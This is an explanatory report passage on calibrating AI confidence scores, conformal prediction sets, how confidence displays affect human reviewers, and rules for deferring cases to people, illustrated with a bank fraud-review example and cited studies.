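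A model that discriminates well also needs to be calibrated. A model could give 52% to every right answer and 51% to every wrong one. Its AUC would be a perfect 1, but the analyst couldn't tell from the scores whether a payment at 51% had an even chance of being right or was almost certainly wrong. She needs to know this to decide whether checking the payment is worthwhile. The bank employee who fixed half of a model's errors and spoiled 3% of its correct decisions reduced the total number of errors only where the model's error rate was above 5.7%. If the analyst fixes and spoils decisions at the same rates, she should check payments with a calibrated confidence of 60% and leave alone those at 97.5%.

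### Repairing the numbers

If a model is consistently overconfident, a developer can correct its scores without retraining it. The developer needs a set of cases with known answers that the model hasn't trained on.

Platt scaling, from 1999, replaces the logit z with az + b before turning it into a probability. The values of a and b are those that best fit the known answers. If they were a = 0.5 and b = 0 for our fraud model, the logit of 2.44 would become 1.22 and the 92% would drop to 77%. A negative b would lower every fraud probability further.

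Temperature scaling is simpler and works with any number of possible answers. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives the first answer 84%. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and that answer gets 63%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the model's top answer and accuracy don't change.

In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and their co-authors tested temperature scaling on a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories. It cut the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. More elaborate corrections often did worse. One with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted quirks in the data used to fit it.

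These repairs do little to improve discrimination. On a yes-or-no task, temperature scaling keeps all cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't change the AUC. Nor can it help the model that gives 90% to everything tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration may also improve on average but remain poor on particular kinds of task, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found when they rescaled confidence scores in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

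The correction also assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to fit it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse on unfamiliar data. A newer method, which retrains a language model to state its confidence more accurately, has the same problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), with confidence averaged over repeated samples, this method cut the ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. The retrained model's ECE on unfamiliar questions was still slightly worse than the model's ECE on familiar questions before retraining.

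### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a corrected percentage, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the basic method. Suppose our bank has a model that sorts customers' messages into 20 topics, and wants sets that include the right topic 90% of the time.

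1. The bank takes 500 past messages with known topics that the model didn't train on.
2. For each message, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right topic. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the 500 scores from low to high and finds the 451st, which is 90% of 501, rounded up. Say it is 0.85.
4. For each new message, it lists every topic whose score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every topic with a probability of at least 15%.

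A message that the model rates as 55% "lost card", 30% "stolen card" and 10% "disputed payment" gets a set of two topics, while one rated 97% "lost card" gets a set of one. A larger set indicates that the model is less certain. The next section discusses whether people decide better when they see such sets.

The guarantee comes from counting, so it holds even if the model is inaccurate. If the new message is the same sort of message as the 500 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls among the lowest 451 is therefore 451/501, or just over 90%.

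A poor model can still meet the guarantee, but its sets will be too large to be useful. If its probabilities were random noise, the sets would have to contain about 18 of the 20 topics to include the right one 90% of the time. The 90% is also an average over all messages, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple version tends to include the right answer too rarely for hard groups of cases and more often than necessary for easy ones. They describe variants that reduce the problem. For the yes-or-no fraud decision, a set containing both "fraud" and "honest" shows the analyst only that the model is too uncertain to exclude either answer.

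### What unfamiliar data do to the guarantee

The counting argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases would not change the probability of the whole collection. The newest case is therefore no more likely than any other to be unusual. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns that people often misunderstand what statisticians mean when they call conformal prediction "distribution-free". The method works for data with any distribution, but that distribution must stay the same between calibration and use.

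Suppose a failed update to the bank's app brings in thousands of messages about a problem that rarely came up in the 500. The new scores are no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the model gives the right topic less than 15% in four out of ten of these messages, the sets will contain it only 60% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%. The sets may not get larger, so their size may not reveal the problem, because a model can give a wrong topic a high probability when a message is unlike any in its training data.

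Statisticians have found partial remedies. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This restores the guarantee if the link between messages and topics hasn't changed and the bank knows, or can accurately estimate from many new messages, how much more common each kind of message has become. For gradual drift, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets users give recent cases more weight, which limits how much the guarantee weakens but doesn't fully restore it.

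If the change is sudden and unknown, only a weaker guarantee is available. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method by Gibbs and Candès that keeps adjusting the sets and guarantees the chosen rate on average over the whole stream of cases. A bank could meet that average over a year and still have very poor sets on the night of the failure, when its staff would need them most.

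### How well current language models' confidence tracks their errors

Recent tests of language models consistently show that stated confidence is usually too high, but their results differ on how much that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and give the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing that margin and calculated the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave themselves a 34% chance on average, but the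 true chance was below 10%. On easy questions, they tended to be underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues suggesting that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while models trained for rewards become overconfident. Reasoning models generally go through a lot of reward-based training, so this popular explanation of overconfidence must be incomplete.

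*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation, and others were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, despite being one of Google's newest models. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

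ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The two leading scores are identical to three decimal places, so that particular comparison is weak. The spread across all 15 models is much better evidence that a buyer has to test the confidence of the specific model it plans to use.

Discrimination varies even more. On the conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had an AUC of 0.71 despite its very poor calibration. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, we calculate a rough 95% range of 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUC, which barely excludes the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Some of the solved problems were closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

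Other results are worse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* is a narrow test of whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to being right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. Of the confidence figures the researchers could read, 81% were at the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for P(True).

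Sampling a model's answer more than once improves confidence estimates considerably. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives the AUC for stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the plain average of the two.

| | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
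|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either one, so a bank could get most of the benefit with about twice the computation. The combined score still depends heavily on the subject, and with two samples it was only 0.65 on law questions.

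Wang and Zhang also found that combining stated confidence over five samples, instead of using one, raised the average AUC from 0.72 to 0.81 and lowered the ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. But it worsened confidence that was already well calibrated. On one set of questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini's ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.11. The model answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so much of the new error must be underconfidence.

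Probes might do better still, but the evidence is limited. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Its stated confidence was at its maximum on 98% of questions and had an AUC of 0.55. The spread of its output probabilities had an AUC of 0.70, and the best probe on its activations had 0.84. A bank can use such a probe only if it runs the model itself or the supplier builds one in.

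## Showing confidence to operators, and what they do with it

A confidence score helps only if it leads the overseer to act differently on the right cases. When our bank's analyst sees "block, 92%", she still has to decide whether to approve the block, check it or reject it. The bank could show her the same information in other forms, and each form would leave her with something different to work out.

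| What she sees | What she has to work out | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage: "block, 92%" | Whether an 8% chance of error justifies a check | It looks precise even if blocks with this score are right only 75% of the time |
| A phrase: "probably fraud" | What probability the phrase stands for | She may read it as 60% when the bank meant 90% |
| A colour band: amber | Where the bank drew the borders between colours | Scores of 79% and 81% may get different colours, while 81% and 99% share one |
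| A short list: "lost card or stolen card" | Which item is right, and whether the right one is missing | She may treat the items as equally likely |
| Highlighted words in a longer answer | Whether the model is unsure of a fact or only of how to word it | Text without highlights looks as if somebody had checked it |
| An alarm when confidence is low | How often these alarms are true | Most of them may be false |
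| Nothing, because confidence is high | How many errors pass without an alarm | Silence looks like a guarantee |

Even a percentage can be ambiguous. If the model gives a payment a 10% probability of fraud and releases it, its confidence in that decision is 90%. An analyst who sees only "release, 10%" might think the model has little confidence in the decision. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which percentages improved people's decisions, but warns that people can find them hard to interpret and act on.

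### Doubt in words

When confidence is expressed in words instead of a number, people have to guess how likely the answer is to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it was introduced with "I am certain it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and never after "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "fairly" and "pretty" may be due to chance. The gap between certainty and doubt is much too wide for that, and it is a problem because "not completely sure" could truthfully describe an answer that has a 95% chance of being right.

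The way a model voices doubt may also matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang report that Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this with a language model that answered medical questions. People relied less on the model's wrong answers when it said "I'm not sure, but...", and they also answered more accurately. An impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but...") reduced reliance on wrong answers less effectively. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work in which hedging made people less willing to accept answers but no more accurate. We should expect this if a model hedges about as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

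Readers tend to trust a model's answers too much when the answers express no doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the confidence they had computed from the model, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

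### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the fraud model makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the screen flags every decision where the model's confidence falls below a threshold. If this flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct decisions, the analyst gets 16 flags on errors and 98 on correct decisions. Only 14% of the 114 flags mark a real error, because correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to one.

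After a few days of this, the analyst may start to dismiss the flags. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If she did the same and chose at random, she would check 16 of the 114 flags and see only about two of the 16 errors.

She would be wrong to ignore the flags, though, because a flagged decision is seven times as likely to be wrong as the average one. Treating each flag as proof of an error would be an even bigger mistake. Suppose that, like the bank employee in the earlier example, she corrects half of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct decisions when she checks them properly.

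| What the analyst does | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every decision | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Checks all 1,000 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| Checks the 114 flagged decisions | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Reverses every flagged decision | 16 | 98 | 102 |

A flag that is wrong six times out of seven can therefore still be useful, provided the analyst treats it as a reason to check the decision. At six minutes each, checking the flagged decisions would take her more than 11 hours, compared with 100 hours for all the decisions.

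The bank can also move the threshold. If the scores of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the trade-off looks like this:

| Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 37% |
| 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| 19 | 1 | 310 | 6% |

Moving from the second row to the third catches three more errors but raises 212 more false alarms, or about 70 for each extra error caught. That many false alarms might be acceptable to catch a missed cancer, but probably not to catch a wrongly blocked laptop purchase.

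No threshold can make up for poor discrimination. The flag in this example requires a score with an AUC of about 0.93, while most of the language-model scores in the previous section had AUCs between 0.6 and 0.84. With an AUC of 0.8, the bank would need 372 flags to catch 16 of the 20 errors, and only 4% of the flags would mark real errors. If the analyst checked them all at her usual rates, she would fix eight errors and introduce about 11 new ones.

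The absence of a flag misleads in the opposite direction. In the original example, the 886 decisions without a flag include four errors, and the analyst has no reason to check any of them. The British mammography readers who missed more cancers when the AI hadn't marked them may have been misled in a similar way.

### Better trust, same accuracy

People can respond sensibly to an AI's stated confidence and still gain nothing from it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers use eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether people in a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, the workers did 40 more, earning five cents for each right answer and losing two for each wrong one.

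In each case, the worker made a prediction, saw some information about the AI's prediction, chose which of the two to submit and then learned whether each was right. Half of the workers also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". These scores were well calibrated.

Workers who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores helped people trust the AI in the right cases, even when its prediction was hidden. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

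The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than the workers at every level of its confidence, so their own predictions were no better even when it was close to guessing. When the AI was confident, the workers mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few of their answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving some workers an advantage by telling them each person's marital status, which their version of the AI didn't use. This made no significant difference to the workers' trust, and showing them the AI's confidence still produced no gain. But the advantage was tiny, because the AI was 83% accurate without marital status and 84% accurate with it. Each combination of conditions also had only nine workers, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

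### Short lists of possible answers

A conformal prediction set gives the overseer a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less certain. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that such a list doesn't show how likely each item is. A doctor who sees only "melanoma or psoriasis" for a skin mark has to guess the chance of melanoma before weighing it against the harm of a delay.

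People also misread the guarantee as applying to the case on the screen, although it holds only on average. Hullman and colleagues found that even some published research describes these guarantees as "personalized".

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. The participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the kinds of thing that names in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list, which varied in length. The researchers set both kinds of list to include the right answer about equally often.

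On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three answers. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. The improvement was greatest when the list contained a single answer. The lists didn't consistently make people faster.

This is good evidence that people can use the length of a list, but it doesn't show that a list is better than a percentage. Nobody in the trial saw a single answer with a confidence score, and the lists of three gave no indication of uncertainty. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, about eight points more often than people with lists. The model alone was also more accurate in the names task. People did better than the model only with the photographs, and they did so even without help.

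In the emotion task, the screen showed people "a 92% probability" that the answer was on the list, which is the misreading that Hullman and colleagues warn about. People then chose an answer from the list 92% of the time. On the other two tasks, the stated figure and the share of answers from the list also matched to within about a point. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that lists of varying length may give people a better sense of when to trust them. But people may simply have matched the stated rate. Leaving the list 8% of the time helps only if the right answer is missing in those cases, and the matching rates don't show that it was.

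A much larger experiment suggests that people often choose answers outside an image classifier's list when they should choose from it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted photographs into 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The strict version required people to choose from the classifier's list, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and name a different category.

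People were more accurate in the strict version at every competitive setting. A simple example makes this less surprising. If 95 of every 100 lists include the right category and a person goes outside the list in ten of those 100 cases, at least five of those ten choices must be wrong, because the right category was on the list.

The experiment doesn't settle whether our bank should remove "Other" from its screen. It used one classifier and 1,200 photographs, and the classifier worked normally throughout. If every item on the list is wrong, an analyst who has to choose from it can't correct the model, and correcting the model is much of the reason for having her there.

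A list with an accurate guarantee may still not be the best one for the person using it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) constructs an example with three possible answers. An ordinary conformal method has to add answers in the order the model ranks them, and with such a list the person is right at most 49% of the time. With a list of only the model's second- and third-ranked answers, the person is right 60% of the time. Leaving out an answer can help if people tend to pick it wrongly, but a designer can find such lists only by studying the mistakes people make. Even then, finding the best list can take an impractical amount of computation.

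### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much less certain than others, and a single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones those are. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether showing confidence in more detail helps. They gave 192 people, who all had degrees but didn't work in medicine, eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing their own answer.

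A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
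| One score | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed, though the experiment can't show that. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly lower their confidence in the AI's answers, as a warning about the AI should.

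The step-by-step diagram also made people less likely to check answers. Those who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people were relying on more output from the same model instead of independent evidence.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because each display used a different method of computing uncertainty. The researchers also deliberately kept poor scores, since real systems produce them. A developer with better scores might get better results from the same displays.

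Other recent studies confirm that displayed confidence affects how people feel more reliably than how well they perform. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw no explanation rated their confidence at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.68 when it wasn't. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when they saw a forecast's uncertainty. Showing them the forecast's past performance as well didn't significantly restore their confidence, which wasn't significantly related to how well they did the task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, reports that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect of that confidence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

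### Why displayed confidence often changes so little

These results are consistent with *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments and found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. But this average combines reliable confidence scores with unreliable ones, and tasks where people could act on a warning with tasks where they couldn't.

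Poorly calibrated scores are probably part of the explanation. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Jingshu Li and colleagues showed people scores that were deliberately too high or too low. People had difficulty noticing the problem, relied on the AI in the wrong cases and made worse decisions. When the researchers disclosed that the scores were inaccurate, people noticed but then relied on the AI too little, so their decisions didn't improve. A warning is therefore a weak substitute for better scores. Good calibration isn't enough either, since accuracy didn't rise in the census experiment even though its scores were well calibrated.

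Lack of feedback could also matter, because an analyst who never learns which blocks were wrong can't tell how reliable a stated confidence of 92% is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. But Zhang and colleagues showed workers the outcome of every case and found no gain in accuracy. Their experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much feedback contributed.

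The most likely reason is that people often have no better basis for a decision when the AI is unsure. In the census task, workers and AI saw nearly the same facts and found the same cases hard. Cresswell and colleagues similarly found that unaided people did worse on the examples for which the model produced longer lists. Guo and colleagues argue theoretically that when two judges' errors overlap heavily, they disagree mostly on cases where both are close to guessing.

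None of these experiments compared people who had strong independent information with people who had none, so this explanation remains partly a guess. Access to other information also isn't sufficient. Participants answering the medical questions could search the web, yet the displays didn't make them more accurate, and one display led to fewer searches.

### Choosing a display

The bank should test its scores on past payments before showing them to an analyst. If too few of the flagged decisions turn out to be wrong (fewer than 5.7% at our analyst's usual rates), checking them will do more harm than good, whatever the flag looks like.

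Operators who see a low confidence score should also have a way to investigate the case, such as the customer's phone number and enough time to call. The census workers had no comparable source of new evidence. The threshold for flagging cases also has to match the number that staff can check. The four analysts in the earlier staffing example could properly check only 30 of the 114 flags raised in an hour.

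A sensible way to show the analyst the score is as a count of past results, such as "Of the last 100 blocks with this score, 60 were right." Similar wording helped the census workers decide when to trust the AI. When there are many possible answers, a list that grows with uncertainty seems better than one of fixed length, though the bank should keep a "none of these" option for decisions where a missing answer could do serious harm. Shading words to show confidence has little support so far.

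The bank should also have analysts check a random sample of unflagged decisions. In the alarm example, only about one in 220 of these is wrong, so a sample of 50 would usually contain no errors. The bank would need thousands of checks to estimate the error rate well, but a much smaller sample could reveal a sudden jump in errors.

The bank can find out whether a display works by running the test suggested earlier on old payments, with the display for some cases and without it for others. Asking analysts how confident they feel would be easier, but the nurse-scheduling study suggests that their answers would be a poor guide to the quality of their decisions.

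## Choosing which cases go to a person

The four analysts in the staffing example can properly check 30 payments an hour, so the bank needs a rule for choosing which 30. One option is deferral, in which the model decides some cases alone and passes the others to an analyst, who decides them herself instead of reviewing the model's decision. Nobody is in the loop for the payments that the model decides. Campagner and colleagues describe deferral as delegation, because either the model or the analyst produces the final judgment, but not both.

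### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule lets the model decide when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the remaining cases to the analyst. The bank can set the threshold based on what each option costs.

If the model decides, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong times the cost of its error. If the analyst decides, the bank pays for her errors and also for her time. Handing over is cheaper when

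model's confidence < 1 − (analyst's error rate × cost of her error + cost of her time) ÷ cost of the model's error

Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank 50 euros whoever makes it, the analyst is wrong on 10% of payments, and each review takes six minutes of her time, which costs 3 euros. Her decisions then cost 0.10 × 50 + 3 = 8 euros on average, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 8/50, or 84%. If the model is 92% confident, its expected cost is 4 euros, so it should decide. If it is 70% confident, its expected cost is 15 euros, so the payment should go to her.

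If a wrong decision cost 500 euros, the threshold would rise to 89.4%. It could never exceed 90%, her accuracy, however expensive mistakes became. If her time cost more than 20 euros a case, the original threshold would fall below 50%. A model's confidence in a yes-or-no decision is never below 50%, so the model should decide every case.

This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains the basic rule. Handing over a case has a fixed cost c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, and the machine answers only if it is at least 1 − c confident. Here c is 8/50, or 0.16.

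When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the bank needs two thresholds. Suppose releasing a fraudulent payment costs 500 euros and blocking an honest one costs 50, while the analyst still misjudges 10% of fraudulent payments and 10% of honest ones. The model should release payments with less than about a 2% probability of fraud, block those above about 44%, and send the rest to the analyst. It would block a payment with a 45% chance of fraud without asking her, because a wrong block costs only 50 euros and she might release a fraud that costs 500.

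A simple rule of this kind can work reasonably well. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested one on chest X-rays from patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous lung condition. Accuracy was 80.8% for physicians alone and 84.7% for the AI alone. When the AI read first and passed on the cases it was unsure about, accuracy was 86.9%, and the AI could decide up to 79% of cases. When physicians read first and passed their doubtful cases to the AI, accuracy was only 82.4%. The margins of error for the AI alone and the AI-first rule overlap a good deal, so the two-point gain is uncertain.

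### Why low confidence isn't enough

The formula above uses the same error rate for the analyst on every payment. In practice she is better at some kinds than others, and she may do even worse than the model on the payments it often gets wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the diagnosis despite its low confidence.

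Suppose the bank's model is calibrated, and 1,000 payments fall into three groups:

| Kind of payment | Number | Model right | Analyst right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 98% | 90% |
| First purchase in a new city | 100 | 70% | 60% |
| Unusual purchase by a customer she can phone | 100 | 85% | 97% |

The model alone makes 61 mistakes. A threshold of 84% sends the analyst the 100 new-city payments, and the total rises to 71. If she instead gets the 100 payments from customers she can phone, the total falls to 49.

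The better rule is to hand over a case only when the person is more likely than the model to be right. If her time costs money, the expected savings from fewer mistakes must also cover that cost. For example, if her review costs three euros per case and a mistake costs 50 euros, she would have to be at least six percentage points more likely to be right.

### Learning to defer

The bank can't look up the analyst's chance of being right about a new payment, but it can estimate it from her past decisions. Madras and his co-authors called their method *learning to defer*. They train the model on the errors of the whole team instead of its own errors alone. In the version that counts mistakes, training tries to minimise

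the model's errors on the cases it keeps + the person's errors on the cases it hands over

Chow's fixed cost is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag call the general form of this objective "computationally hard to optimize". Training usually works through many small adjustments, but a small adjustment often leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so it gives no hint about which way to go. Their solution was to treat "hand over" as one more answer the model can give, alongside "fraud" and "honest", and to minimise a smoother quantity for each past case:

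−log(probability of the right answer) − *m* × log(probability of "hand over")

Here *m* is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The first term always rewards the model for favouring the right answer, while the second rewards it for handing over a case only if the person got it right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training this way leads to the better rule above. Suppose a type of payment is fraudulent 70% of the time and the analyst is right about it 80% of the time. The ideal model gives "fraud" 39%, "honest" 17% and "hand over" 44%. Because "hand over" has the highest figure, the payment goes to the analyst.

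Training both parts together also lets the model concentrate on the cases the person finds difficult. In one experiment, a simulated person recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training made the team 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately and used the answer from whichever was more confident. The gain was smaller with a simulated person based on real people's answers. That person was 95.2% accurate alone and 96.3% with the jointly trained model, which classified about half of the images.

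The method needs past cases for which the bank knows the right answer and what the analyst decided before seeing the model's decision. Such records are expensive to collect, so Mozannar and Sontag also tried collecting them for only some of the cases and training a second model to predict the person's mistakes on the rest.

Deferral can also make a team less fair than either of its members. In an experiment on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier, 3 for a simulated person, and 45 when the more confident of the two decided each tweet. A bank that tests the model and the analyst only separately would miss a problem like this.

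### CoDoC

A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI usually can't retrain it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a system called CoDoC for this situation. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

CoDoC's only input for a new image is the AI's confidence score. To set it up, researchers need past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and passes an image to clinicians if they do better than the AI at that score. One setting controls how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. CoDoC also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, because few past cases may have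 the same score. Smoothing helped when there were few past cases, but with many, a plain search for the best thresholds did about as well.

The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the share of sick people found, followed by the share of healthy people correctly cleared.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, normally read by two people | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
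| American mammograms, read by one person | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, third of five AI systems | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, fifth of five AI systems | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

In the British test, CoDoC cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false positives than with the usual two readers, although the percentages in the table work out to a drop of about 20%. The American result depends on only about 30 cancers.

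For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial systems. With the other two, which were the most accurate, it cleared more healthy people but missed more sick ones. Even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by fitting a far more flexible rule directly to the test answers, it barely improved on those two, so no rule that used only their confidence scores could have helped much. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

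CoDoC's main weakness as evidence is that nobody used it on patients. The researchers took decisions that clinicians had already made while reading every image and calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between them and the AI. Google DeepMind (2023) itself described the medical settings as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that clinicians would read as accurately if they saw only the images that the AI handed over. (A later section covers a Swedish trial that used AI to triage mammograms in real screening.)

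### Newer rules

Some later work reduces how many cases need a person. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. When used to detect fluid around the lungs, this version referred 36% of patients to a person instead of 69%, with the same score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

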